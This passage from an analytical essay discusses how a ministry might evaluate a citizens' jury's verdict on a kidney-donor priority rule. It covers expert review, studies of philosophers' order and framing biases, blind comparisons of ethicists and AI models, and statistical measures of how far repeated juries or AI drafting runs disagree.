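The ministry has good reason to show the jury's work to experts, because they may spot mistakes that all 200 jurors share. If the jurors all believe that the donor rule would double the supply of kidneys, someone who runs a transplant unit would probably see the error at once. How far the ministry should rely on experts depends on what it asks them to check.

### What an expert can check

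Facts are the easiest thing for experts to review. A statistician can compare the waiting times the jurors were given with hospital records, and a colleague who takes the opposite view of the rule can repeat the comparison. The ministry can also judge how reliable the statistician is by checking whether her past figures were right.

The review should cover information that the jurors dismissed as well as what they used. Rountree (2021), in *Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation*, analysed recordings of two Citizens' Initiative Reviews in Oregon in 2012. He found that panelists judged experts' claims largely by whether they seemed verifiable, and that this standard shaped what they thought anyone could know. One panel, considering whether to spend a corporate tax refund on schools, disputed whether the legislature would cut other school funding to match. Nobody can verify that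 in advance, but a specialist in state budgets could say how often legislatures do this.

Rountree also mentions the danger that panelists repeat what expert witnesses tell them, although most of the research he cites shows citizens questioning experts closely. The reviewers should therefore not be the witnesses or their close colleagues, who would naturally consider a jury well informed if it repeated their views.

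Checking whether the process was fair takes more judgment. An observer can find out from recordings how long each juror spoke and whether both sides' witnesses had equal time. She must also decide whether equal time was fair, which is doubtful if nearly every doctor is on one side. But supporters and opponents of the donor rule can usually agree on such standards before they know the result.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful checklist for reviewing the jury's reasoning. It divides moral competence into five skills: noticing the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why each matters, combining the reasons into a conclusion, and recognising what further information would help. A reviewer could ask whether the jurors noticed that illness prevents some people from becoming donors, and whether their conclusion follows from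 their reasons.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to assess moral reasoning separately from verdicts. Moral philosophers do not agree on a theory, so anyone who marks answers right or wrong has to pick a theory first. A correct answer reached for bad reasons is also a poor guide to the next case. The paper is about AI systems that help people think through moral problems, but the argument applies to juries too.

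Reviewers can only partly judge the reasoning separately from the verdict, though. Two reviewers who disagree about the donor rule can both see that a report contradicts itself. They probably won't agree on whether the jurors gave enough weight to fairness, because most of their disagreement is about fairness. Galatolo and colleagues accept that nobody can judge the moral importance of an action's consequences without some background theory. To address this, they start from abstract values, such as loyalty, and work out what each requires in the situation.

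An expert who reviews the verdict itself needs more reliable moral judgment than the jurors have. The ministry can check a statistician's reliability against the records, but it has no such check for an ethicist's moral judgment.

### Who rates the discussion

In *A framework for assessing the quality of democratic deliberation* (2011), Raymond De Vries and colleagues proposed a way to rate discussions, arguing that the results of deliberation are only as trustworthy as the deliberation itself. They applied the framework to a project in which randomly selected older people discussed when relatives may consent to dementia research on a patient's behalf. They reported that participants were very satisfied, learned and used new information, treated each other respectfully, and reasoned together towards recommendations for society.

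These findings call for different raters:

| Finding | Who is best placed to rate it |
|---|---|
| Participants were satisfied | The participants |
| They learned new information | Anyone with a factual quiz to give them before and after |
| They used it in discussion | Someone who knows the subject and reads the transcripts |
| They were respectful | Participants and observers, whose answers may differ |
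| They reasoned together towards recommendations | Observers who had no part in organising the sessions |

De Vries and colleagues applied the framework themselves, which is reasonable for a first attempt. But researchers who believe in deliberation may be generous about what counts as reasoning together. A ministry that wanted a more reliable result could have two outsiders rate the transcripts separately, then report how often they agreed. It could also remove the final vote from the transcripts, so that the raters would not rate the jury higher for reaching a conclusion they liked.

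Reviewers can give all of these ratings without taking a position on dementia research. A polite, well-informed group could therefore score highly even if its recommendation were terrible, as it could on a checklist of fair procedure.

### When the choice of experts settles the result

If the ministry picks only ethicists who favour the donor rule, it has settled the review in advance. The same thing can happen less visibly if it picks "leading" ethicists in a country where scholars become leading ethicists partly by holding views that other scholars already share.

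Defining quality as agreement with an expert has the same flaw. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, she rated how strongly each possible response satisfied or violated four duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She then said which response was right. The program searched for a rule that fit all her answers and used it to predict her advice in new cases.

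MedEthEx needed one definite answer for each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A high agreement score would therefore show that it had copied its trainer well, but another trainer might have produced a different program with an equally high score. Experiments that score groups of AI models by how often they match reviewers' verdicts have the same limitation.

Balancing the panel doesn't make the experts' vote informative, even if it seems fairer. If the ministry picks two ethicists who favour the rule and two who oppose it, they will probably split two against two because of how the ministry chose them. Their comments can still be valuable. If an ethicist who supports the rule says that the jury's case against it is strong, the ministry learns something that its choice of panel didn't determine.

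The ministry could also check whether reviewers mark reasoning down when they dislike the conclusion. It could write two short reports of similar quality, one for the rule and one against, and ask every reviewer to rate both. A reviewer who always finds the opposing report badly argued is judging its conclusion rather than its reasoning.

### Whether philosophers give steadier verdicts

Some philosophers think that training in philosophy makes people better judges of moral cases. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* describes the usual argument, which is that ordinary people's unreliable moral judgments are no more reason to doubt moral philosophy than their mistaken ideas about motion are to doubt physics.

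Researchers can test whether irrelevant details affect philosophers' verdicts, even though they cannot directly test whether those verdicts are correct. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman did this with the trolley problem. In their Switch version, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can stop the boxcar only by pushing a heavy man in front of it. Many people accept Switch and reject Push, and philosophers have long argued about why.

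Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed the cases in different orders to philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the share of each group that rated the two actions as equally good or bad:

| Group | Switch shown first | Push shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
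| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialise or are competent in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who started with Push usually condemned it and then judged Switch harshly to match. Those who started with Switch often accepted it and still condemned Push. The order affected philosophers at least as much as other people, and the 91 in the last row had, if anything, the largest shift.

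The order also seemed to affect philosophers' principles. Afterwards, participants read a version of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who had seen Push first. When a second pair of cases was also arranged to push people in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Non-philosophers did not show this pattern. Schwitzgebel suggests that philosophical skill in such cases is mostly skill at finding principles to justify judgments already made.

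That suggestion now looks less secure. In a second experiment, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) did not replicate the effect on philosophers' principles. Of those who saw Switch first, 59% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of the rest. But the effect on judgments about the cases was as clear as before.

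The second experiment tested whether philosophers would do better when encouraged to reflect. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The researchers told half of each group to think of arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds on the first one against 49 for the other participants, but the order of the cases affected both sets of participants equally. Order also affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the problem, and those who said they had expertise in it.

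Wording had an even larger effect. In one case, a disease would kill 800 people unless the authorities acted. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and a gamble that had a one in four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Some read the options described by how many people would be saved, and others by how many would die. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the first case they read described people being saved, and 79% when it described people dying. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

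One possible defence is that these answers are rational. Someone may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the safe programme more attractive, and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which makes it less attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected people's answers to the second case they read about as much as the first, but it affected them less. They add that experts who knew this kind of puzzle should have been less affected.

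Schwitzgebel (2015) concludes that philosophers' judgments about cases may be too unstable to support theories. That is a fair worry about quick verdicts on trolley problems, but an expert panel does much more than think alone for a minute and a half. Reviewers of the donor rule would have the jury's reasons and could argue with each other for weeks. Still, the experiments show that the ministry should not assume that a philosopher's first reaction is steadier than a juror's.

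### Signs of a small advantage

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople for a wider range of biases. Each participant read five cases, with wording that they expected either to raise or to lower agreement with a moral claim. In one case, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Half the participants read that the noise would result in the swimmers being saved, and half that it would result in the fisherman being killed.

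Across the five cases, wording affected both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the shark case, wording significantly affected only laypeople. The published conclusion, which the blog Ethical Psychology (2021) reproduced, is that philosophers were less biased in two of the five cases, the shark case and one like the disease puzzle. When Schwitzgebel asked about multiple comparisons, Wiegmann acknowledged that the philosophers' advantage in the shark case would not survive a correction for them.

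One of the five cases also cast doubt on earlier evidence against philosophers. Kevin Tobia and colleagues had reported that philosophers, like other people, judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group and think it probably does not exist.

These results suggest that philosophers have a small advantage on some cases and none on others. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody can predict without testing which cases those are. The ministry should therefore vary the reviewers' instructions. Half could read that the donor rule gives registered donors priority, and half that it makes everyone else wait longer. If the halves disagree, the reviewers' verdict depends on wording, and the ministry should not use it to correct the jury's.

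### Ethicists and AI models in blind comparisons

Kilov and colleagues had 12 moral philosophers, 22 laypeople and six AI models analyse new moral cases with irrelevant details mixed in. Then 586 members of the public compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better answer on each of the five skills.

Philosophers did not significantly outperform laypeople on any of the five criteria. Their best result was on drawing clear overall conclusions, where they scored 0.10 higher, meaning assessors would prefer the philosopher's answer about 52% of the time. Three models did significantly worse than laypeople at picking out what mattered morally. Assessors would prefer an answer from the weakest of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, over a layperson's about 41% of the time. In an earlier experiment, every model matched or beat laypeople, but it used published cases, which contained less irrelevant detail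 and may have been in the models' training data. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

The tie between philosophers and laypeople is less clear than it looks. For each case, assessors saw only the best answer from each group, which the researchers had picked from about five lay answers but only three by philosophers. The larger pool probably helped the laypeople. The assessors also disagreed a good deal. On average, 73% of them chose the more popular answer in a pair, but the larger side would average 64% if eight people chose at random.

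A more basic problem is that laypeople judged the contest. If philosophers notice things that most people miss, lay judges may not give them credit for it. But if philosophers judged instead, critics could object that they prefer answers written in their own style.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah advises readers. Appiah's replies were published after the model's release, so it could not have memorised them. Laypeople, business students and an expert panel of academics and clergy then judged both sets of advice without knowing who had written them.

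Participants rated single pieces of advice from the two sources as equally useful. When they chose between the two, they picked GPT-4 57% of the time. The share was 59.6% among laypeople, 55.5% among experts and 51.3% among business students, and only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant on its own. There were just 11 experts, and their result is compatible with experts preferring GPT-4 anywhere from about a third to three quarters of the time. It therefore does not establish that experts and laypeople agree.

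Style may explain part of such results. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which were which, and the adults rated GPT-4's higher. The human answers came from university students, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that raters were responding to how the model wrote. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Kilov and colleagues did not do this, but suggest that future studies could have a model rephrase the human answers.

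Meincke and colleagues also tested how knowing the author affects people's judgments of moral advice. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% of one group said they would rather hear from a human expert than from an AI. In a second group, which saw both pieces of advice with the authors' names, 53.2% preferred Appiah's. In a third, which saw them without names, 46.3% did. *A moral Turing test* similarly found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a person had written, whoever the real author was. Both results count against Sætra's worry that people go easy on a statement because a machine wrote it, at least for personal moral advice. A ministry that asks experts to compare a jury's statement with a machine's should still hide the authors, because a bias in either direction would distort the comparison.

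These studies compare people's judgments of how useful or well reasoned the answers are. An ethicist and a model could tie because both give good advice, or because the judges cannot tell good advice from advice that merely reads well.

### Philosophers or laypeople

The case for philosophers is that they have practice with arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, despite their own results, cite research in which philosophers did better than others on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and others at evaluating arguments and evidence. Suppose that the ministry's jurors oppose priority for registered donors because it penalises people who cannot donate, but support priority for anyone who has given a kidney to a relative. A philosopher would ask what the difference is. The jurors may have a good answer, such as that the person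 who gave to a relative has actually lost a kidney, but they might never have had to state it.

Defenders of laypeople reply that spotting an inconsistency does not show which of the conflicting judgments to give up. A philosopher may be good at defending whichever one suits her theory. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium*, argues that the public is the better source of judgments about particular cases because its judgments are less tainted by commitment to general principles. A philosopher who has defended a theory of fairness for 20 years already knows what it implies for the donor rule, and Rawls excluded verdicts drawn from a theory in this way when he described his competent judges.

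Laypeople also have principles, but Baderin needs to claim only that they judge by them less often than philosophers do. In her version, members of the public supply judgments about cases, and the philosopher supplies principles and tries to make the two fit. She discusses the objection that philosophers' judgments are more carefully considered, but finds too little evidence that they are more reliable to justify excluding the public. The order-effect experiments support her on that point.

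Laypeople may also have wider experience of the interests at stake. All nine philosophers whose answers Kilov and colleagues used were under 45, and seven were men. People of that age seldom need a kidney, while a jury drawn from the whole population is more likely to include someone who has cared for a relative on dialysis. Rountree cites British citizens' panels on the shortage of organs for transplant, whose members based their trust in experts partly on how close the experts seemed to patients' experience.

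Philosophers can answer that jurors who have experience of one interest may lack experience of the others. A juror whose sister died on the waiting list knows that loss far better than she knows the position of someone whose faith forbids donation, and she may find it harder to be impartial. With only 20 jurors, some affected groups will have no member on the jury. These are good reasons to call patients and religious objectors as witnesses, but they don't show that philosophers understand those people any better than jurors do.

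The public may not see philosophers as moral experts. In *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* (Schmittat and Burgmer, 2020), laypeople associated moral expertise with a virtuous character and concern for others, and considered formal training less important than for other kinds of expert. They suggested judges as an example, but the judges in the study did not see themselves as moral experts and had little faith in moral expertise. If the ministry wants an ethicist's approval in order to reassure the public about the verdict, it may not have that effect.

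### When experts and jurors disagree

Suppose a hospital can choose between two AI systems that predict which kidney transplants will last. One is right 90% of the time, but nobody can explain its individual predictions. The other is right 80% of the time and gives reasons. Two citizens' juries have considered a choice of this kind. Suppose a jury chooses the more accurate system, and a panel of ethicists and lawyers prefers the one that explains itself. The ministry should find out what the disagreement is about before deciding that the jury is wrong or the panel is out of touch.

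Part of the disagreement may be factual. A computer scientist might know that the explanations are unreliable because the system produces them separately from its predictions, or that a better explainable system exists and would close the gap. The jurors should defer to her on such facts unless another specialist disagrees. If the ministry tells them and they change their minds, the review has corrected a mistake without anyone judging their moral views.

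The lawyers and jurors may also disagree about what an explanation is for. The lawyers may have patients' appeals in mind, since a patient can hardly challenge a refusal without knowing the reason for it. The jurors may have been thinking of a doctor who only wants the best match. Each group has noticed an interest that the other overlooked, and each should hear the other's point before anyone counts votes.

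The remaining question may be one of value: whether being able to tell patients why is worth ten more wrong predictions in every hundred. Nothing in the research on philosophers suggests that the panel's answer is more reliable than the jury's. The panel may still have a better argument, and the ministry could find out by sending each group the other's reasons and asking for a reply. It should leave out names and titles, because jurors may defer to a professor without being persuaded.

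## Repeated runs of the same process

The ministry can test whether the jury's verdict was partly luck without consulting an ethicist. It can convene 20 different citizens, give them the same witnesses and the same four days, and see whether they also reject the donor rule. If they accept it, the first verdict probably depended on which people the ministry happened to pick or how their discussion happened to go.

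### Measuring scatter without a target

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein explain in *Noise* (2021) why this check does not require knowing the right answer. Someone who looks at a shooting target from behind cannot see the bullseye, so she cannot tell how far the shots landed from it, but she can see how widely the holes are scattered. The book calls unwanted scatter in judgments "noise" and recommends that organisations measure it with a "noise audit", in which several professionals independently judge the same cases.

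Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, describe a study that applied the same idea to individual doctors. In it, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 patients, five of whom appeared twice. The researchers could not find out what had happened to the patients, but they could compare each doctor's two estimates. These differed by 10 percentage points or less in 62% of cases, by 11 to 20 points in 25%, and by more than 20 points in 13%. A doctor who gives the same patient a 30% chance and later a 55% chance has made at least one bad estimate, even if nobody knows which.

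The same reasoning works for a moral question with a numerical answer. Suppose that five juries decide how many months of extra priority a registered donor should get, and answer 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If there is a right answer, then

average squared error = (average answer − right answer)² + variance

The average answer is 6 and the variance is 8. If the right answer is 6, the average squared error is 8. If the right answer is 0, because donors should get no priority, it is 36 + 8 = 44. The error is at least 8 whatever the right answer is, so the ministry can calculate this minimum without having an opinion on organ donation. On a yes-or-no question, if three juries out of ten accept the rule and seven reject it, at least three are wrong.

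There is no corresponding maximum, because ten juries that all reject the rule could all be wrong.

### How often people change their own answers

Some scatter would remain even if the ministry reconvened the same 20 jurors, because people answer the same moral question differently on different days. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, mostly in the UK, about six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by sacrificing one. Participants rated each action from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), then rated it again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. On the average dilemma, 49% of people changed their rating, typically by about two points, and 14% switched from one side of the scale to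 the other.

These changes would not matter much if people had good reasons for them. To check, the researchers asked 241 of the same people a third time. Those who had changed a rating before were more likely to change it again, whereas someone with a new reason should have kept the new answer. About 16% said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it with others, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the switches between sides. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that some participants may not have taken imaginary dilemmas seriously, so people's judgments may be more stable about real decisions.

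Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, studied a question closer to the ministry's. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two experiments, 52 people answered enough questions to be included in the analysis. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, mixed in with other pairs and with their positions swapped at random. On three pairs where almost everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

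These figures understate how often two sessions would disagree. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time, two of her answers chosen at random will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

The instability does not seem to come from haste. People took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice, against 6 seconds over the others. Their answers also varied more when the two patients were nearly equal by their own priorities, as estimated from their other choices. This is fairly reassuring, because someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving does little wrong by her own standards in choosing either.

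Close calls can still decide a jury's verdict. Suppose each of the ministry's 20 jurors independently had a 14% chance of switching sides if asked again a week later. The 13 to 7 vote against the donor rule would then become a tie or a majority in favor about one time in seven. The same switching rate would lower the survey's 62% approval to about 59% and would almost never overturn the majority.

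Results vary even more when the jurors are replaced. If 60% of the public hold a view, a randomly chosen group of 21 will have a majority for it about 83% of the time. Two such groups will therefore have opposite majorities in more than a quarter of cases, even if discussion changes nobody's mind. Two random surveys of 1,000 people would almost never differ this way. A large survey of raw opinion is more stable than any jury because of its size, which is a good reason not to treat stability as a measure of overall quality.

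### Two juries on AI explanations

Few organisers pay for a second jury. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports an exception. In February 2019 the organisers held a five-day jury of 18 people in Manchester and another in Coventry on whether AI systems should explain their decisions. Both juries had the same facilitators, materials and presentations, and the organisers tried to match jurors' earlier views on automated decisions to those in a national survey.

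The jurors compared three AI systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. System B was as accurate as an expert and explained them partly. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. The jurors voted anonymously on which system to use for diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, recruiting staff and dealing with offenders.

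Van der Veer and colleagues describe the two juries' votes as comparable on everything except recruitment. The agreement on health is impressive. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose System C for strokes and 33 chose it for kidneys, so at least 13 of the 18 jurors in each city chose it for strokes and at least 15 for kidneys. The agreement on offenders means less, because System A got 15 votes, B got 13 and C got 8, so the juries were similar mainly in that both were divided.

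On recruitment, the juries voted as follows:

| System | Manchester | Coventry |
|---|---|---|
| A: least accurate, full explanation | 6 | 1 |
| B: as accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 6 | 14 |
| C: most accurate, no explanation | 6 | 3 |

System B got 33% of the votes in Manchester and 78% in Coventry, a gap of 0.44. To see whether chance could explain this, suppose that both juries were random samples from one population in which 20 out of 36 people, or 0.56, prefer B. The standard error of the gap is then

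√(0.56 × 0.44 × (1/18 + 1/18)) ≈ 0.17

The gap is about 2.7 times this, which would rarely happen by chance. Since 18 is a small number, an exact calculation is better. If someone shuffled the 36 votes and dealt them to the two cities at random, a gap this large in either direction would appear about 1.8% of the time.

One reason for caution is that a large gap is more likely to turn up somewhere among four scenarios than in one chosen beforehand. If all four were equally likely to produce such a gap, at least one would do so about 7% of the time. The health scenarios could not have produced one, because too few jurors voted against System C, but a gap for System A or C would have been equally noticeable, so 7% is a reasonable rough figure.

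The calculation also treats the 36 votes as independent, although the jurors had spent days in discussion. If one persuasive juror in Coventry won over five others, their six votes are not six separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between votes within a group. With 18 jurors per group and ρ at only 0.1, the variance is 2.7 times as large and the standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.27. The gap is then about 1.6 standard errors, which is unremarkable.

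The votes are therefore weak evidence that people in Coventry and Manchester have different views on recruitment. But the result is no more stable for that, because if discussion can swing several jurors together, the outcome depends heavily on which jury the organisers happened to hold. The combined figure of 56% for System B doesn't match either jury's vote. The organisers would have reported no preference if they had held only the Manchester jury, and a clear win for B if they had held only the Coventry one.

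### Two juries on patient records

Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, held two three-day juries in the same area, Greater Manchester, with the same five witnesses. Each had 17 members. They considered whether a health service body should be allowed to link people's records from doctors and hospitals, remove their names, and use the result for purposes such as research. While writing their reports, the juries voted on three questions:

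| Question | Jury 1 | Jury 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Should the body be allowed to create the records? | 17 yes, 0 no | 13 yes, 4 no |
| Should it only publish its plans, or also give patients a choice? | 8 publish only, 9 choice | 5 publish only, 12 choice |
| Should patients have to opt in, or be able to opt out? | 1 opt in, 16 opt out | 5 opt in, 12 opt out |

The two juries gave very similar reasons in their reports. Both thought public benefit was the main justification for giving an organisation access, and both distrusted organisations that might use the data only for private gain. Tully and colleagues conclude that the second jury was more cautious and wanted patients to have more control.

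That conclusion rests on small differences. Dividing the same votes between the juries at random would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about one time in ten on the first question and one time in six on opting in. The caution also partly disappeared. The second jury cast four votes against creating the records on the second day, but a day later nobody in either jury chose "no" on the final questionnaire. The questionnaire offered five answers instead of two, so the earlier votes may have been objections to a scheme without safeguards.

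The two juries gave similar reasons but did not always reach the same decision. Jurors also said which of seven kinds of organisation should have access, and the two majorities agreed on five. The first jury would have given access to local authority staff planning care homes and to a private company comparing deaths after surgery on a hospital's behalf, each by 10 votes to 7. The second would have refused both by 11 to 6.

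These jurors also filled in the questionnaire on the first morning, before hearing the evidence, so the stability of raw opinion and refined judgment can be compared in the same people. At that point, the number of jurors in favour of access differed between the two juries by an average of 2.7 across the seven organisations. After three days the average difference was 2.4, so the process had made the juries hardly more alike.

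The direction of change was much more stable. In both juries, support for access rose or stayed the same for all seven organisations. If this came from learning about the benefits of research, it counts in favour of the process. But both juries heard the same people make the case, so a particularly good speaker on one side would have had the same effect on both. One juror suspected that differences in the quality of the presentations were a deliberate attempt at manipulation.

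### Three juries on wind farms

Differences between juries are evidence of instability only if the juries were alike in everything that ought to affect the answer. In *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (2021), Thompson, Escobar and colleagues report on three deliberately different juries they held in Scotland in 2013 and 2014. Coldstream had no wind farm nearby, Helensburgh had a proposal for one, and Aberfeldy already had a large one. Each jury met for two days to discuss what principles should guide wind farm development in Scotland. The table gives jurors' average opinion of wind power and energy policy, from −12 (most negative) to 12 (most positive).

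| Jury | Jurors | Start | After the first day's evidence | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream | 15 | 2.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh | 14 | 0.43 | −6.57 | −8.21 |
| Aberfeldy | 18 | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.28 |

The difference between the most and least favourable juries grew from about 4 points to more than 10. Nearly all the growth came from Helensburgh, where opinion fell by 7 points on the day of the evidence, before the main deliberation.

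Thompson and colleagues think the prospect of an unfamiliar development nearby made the Helensburgh jurors more hostile. They may be right, but the jury was also unbalanced. It had ten men and four women, and most of those who failed to turn up were moderate supporters of wind energy. The one remaining supporter reported feeling like "the only one". Two of the five witnesses at Coldstream were also different, although the researchers thought this mattered little.

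With so many differences, nobody can tell how much of the gap was luck. The juries might all have been right if the question had been whether to build a wind farm in each town. But it was about principles for the whole country, so a government that had consulted only Helensburgh would have received poor advice about what Scots in general would conclude. A few absences can also make a large difference. Organisers can reduce this risk by recruiting reserves who hold each of the main views, as well as matching them on age and sex.

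### Juries that met twice without knowing it

A second jury with new members changes both the people and the course of their discussion. To separate these effects, researchers would have to bring the same people back, but the jurors would remember each other and might repeat their earlier verdict. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened online juries whose members knew each other only by pseudonyms. The researchers changed the pseudonyms between sessions, so that jurors temporarily did not know they had deliberated together before, and gave the reconvened jury a similar case.

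Hu and colleagues found that juries were as consistent as individuals. Earlier research had suggested that juries would be inconsistent, because if each speaker influences those who follow, a chance remark at the start can lead the same group to a different verdict. Hu and colleagues also found that combining the group members' views without deliberation made the results less consistent. The legal news site JD Supra quotes their conclusion that society's trust in groups is "well founded — but only when they deliberate".

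Hu and colleagues report that the juries were consistent partly because discussion strengthened the initial majority. Suppose 12 jurors start 7 to 5 in favour of a claim and end 11 to 1. If the same 12 people deliberate again, they will probably start near 7 to 5 and finish near 11 to 1. But another 12 people who start 5 to 7 will finish near 1 to 11. The strengthening that makes each jury agree with itself would make these two juries disagree more sharply, and each would seem very sure of its answer.

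The experiment is therefore good evidence that online juries do not drift at random, but it does not show whether 20 different citizens would reject the donor rule. The ministry could get some idea by recording the jurors' opinions on the first morning. If 12 of the 20 already opposed the rule, the 13 to 7 verdict reflects whom the ministry picked more than what the jurors did together.

### Rerunning a system that drafts statements

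Repeating a citizens' jury costs as much as holding the first one, but repeating an AI-mediated process can be almost free. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same written opinions can produce a different group statement each time. The ministry could feed 20 citizens' opinions on the donor rule into a drafting system 100 times, each with a new random seed, and count how many statements support the rule.

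If 80 statements opposed the rule and 20 supported it, two runs chosen at random would contradict each other 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Publishing only one statement would then be misleading, even if the participants liked it. Statements with the same verdict can also differ in their conditions or in which objections they mention, so two human readers could record these details for each statement without knowing which run it came from.

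These reruns would measure only the randomness in the machine. To learn whether the result also depends on the participants, the ministry would need to repeat the process with new people. The virtual citizens' assembly did this by having several groups use the Habermas Machine on the same questions.

An operator can also make a system perfectly repeatable by fixing its random start. The system will then produce the same statement every time from the same paragraphs, but that statement is as arbitrary as any of the other 99 it might have produced. Anyone who reports that a system is stable should therefore say whether its random start was allowed to vary.

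### A process that always gives the same answer

The easiest way to be stable is to ignore the question. A jury that recommended "further consultation" on every subject would score perfectly however often the ministry repeated it. Psychologists who study expertise met this problem when they tried to identify good judges in fields without known answers. As Mellers and colleagues explain, one proposal by David Weiss and James Shanteau is that a good judge should do two things: give similar answers to similar cases (consistency) and different answers to different cases (discrimination). Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, which also bears the name of the statistician William Cochran, divides one by the other:

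ratio = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance between the average answers to different cases, multiplied by the number of runs. Inconsistency is the average variance between repeated answers to the same case. Statisticians call these the mean squares between and within cases.

Suppose that the ministry asks three processes how much priority, from 0 to 10, each of three patients should have, and runs each process twice:

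| | Process A | Process B | Process C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a kidney to a relative | 9, 8 | 5, 5 | 10, 4 |
| Registered as a donor | 6, 5 | 5, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Refused to register | 3, 2 | 5, 5 | 6, 0 |
| **Discrimination** | 18 | 0.17 | 8 |
| **Inconsistency** | 0.5 | 0.17 | 18 |
| **Ratio** | 36 | 1 | 0.44 |

For Process A, the average answers are 8.5, 5.5 and 2.5. Their variance is 9, so with two runs the discrimination is 2 × 9 = 18. The two answers to each case differ by one point, which gives a variance of 0.5. If the ministry looked only at inconsistency, it would choose Process B, which gives almost the same answer for everyone. But Process A has a far higher ratio, and Process B does no better than a process that picks numbers at random, which would score about 1 on average. A process that answered 5 every time would have no ratio, because its discrimination and inconsistency would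 both be zero.

Some evidence links the ratio to accuracy on tasks that have right answers. Mellers and colleagues cite a study of experienced golfers in which those with higher ratios putted more accurately. They also studied "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants in tournaments for predicting world events. In tests of how they interpreted phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful", superforecasters did at least as well as ordinary forecasters and students on both consistency and discrimination. But we have no comparable way to check the accuracy of moral judgments, so these results only indirectly support using the ratio on them.

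The ratio also has practical drawbacks. Lee et al. (2012) object that such methods require knowing the answers to the discrimination questions, and that asking the same questions repeatedly takes a long time. The first problem is especially serious for moral questions. Someone who thinks that every patient should have equal priority, whatever they have done about donation, would answer 5 for all three patients and get no credit. Using the test in the table therefore means assuming that donors and refusers deserve different treatment, which is what people dispute. The ministry would have to use cases that both sides want to distinguish, such as a patient who would gain 20 years from a kidney and one who would gain a week.

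Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe a way to estimate a person's inconsistency without repeating cases. The method fits a formula to the person's judgments, using features of each case such as age or time on the waiting list. It counts the share of the variance that the formula cannot explain, 1 − R², as inconsistency. But a person who consistently follows a rule too complicated for the formula will look inconsistent.

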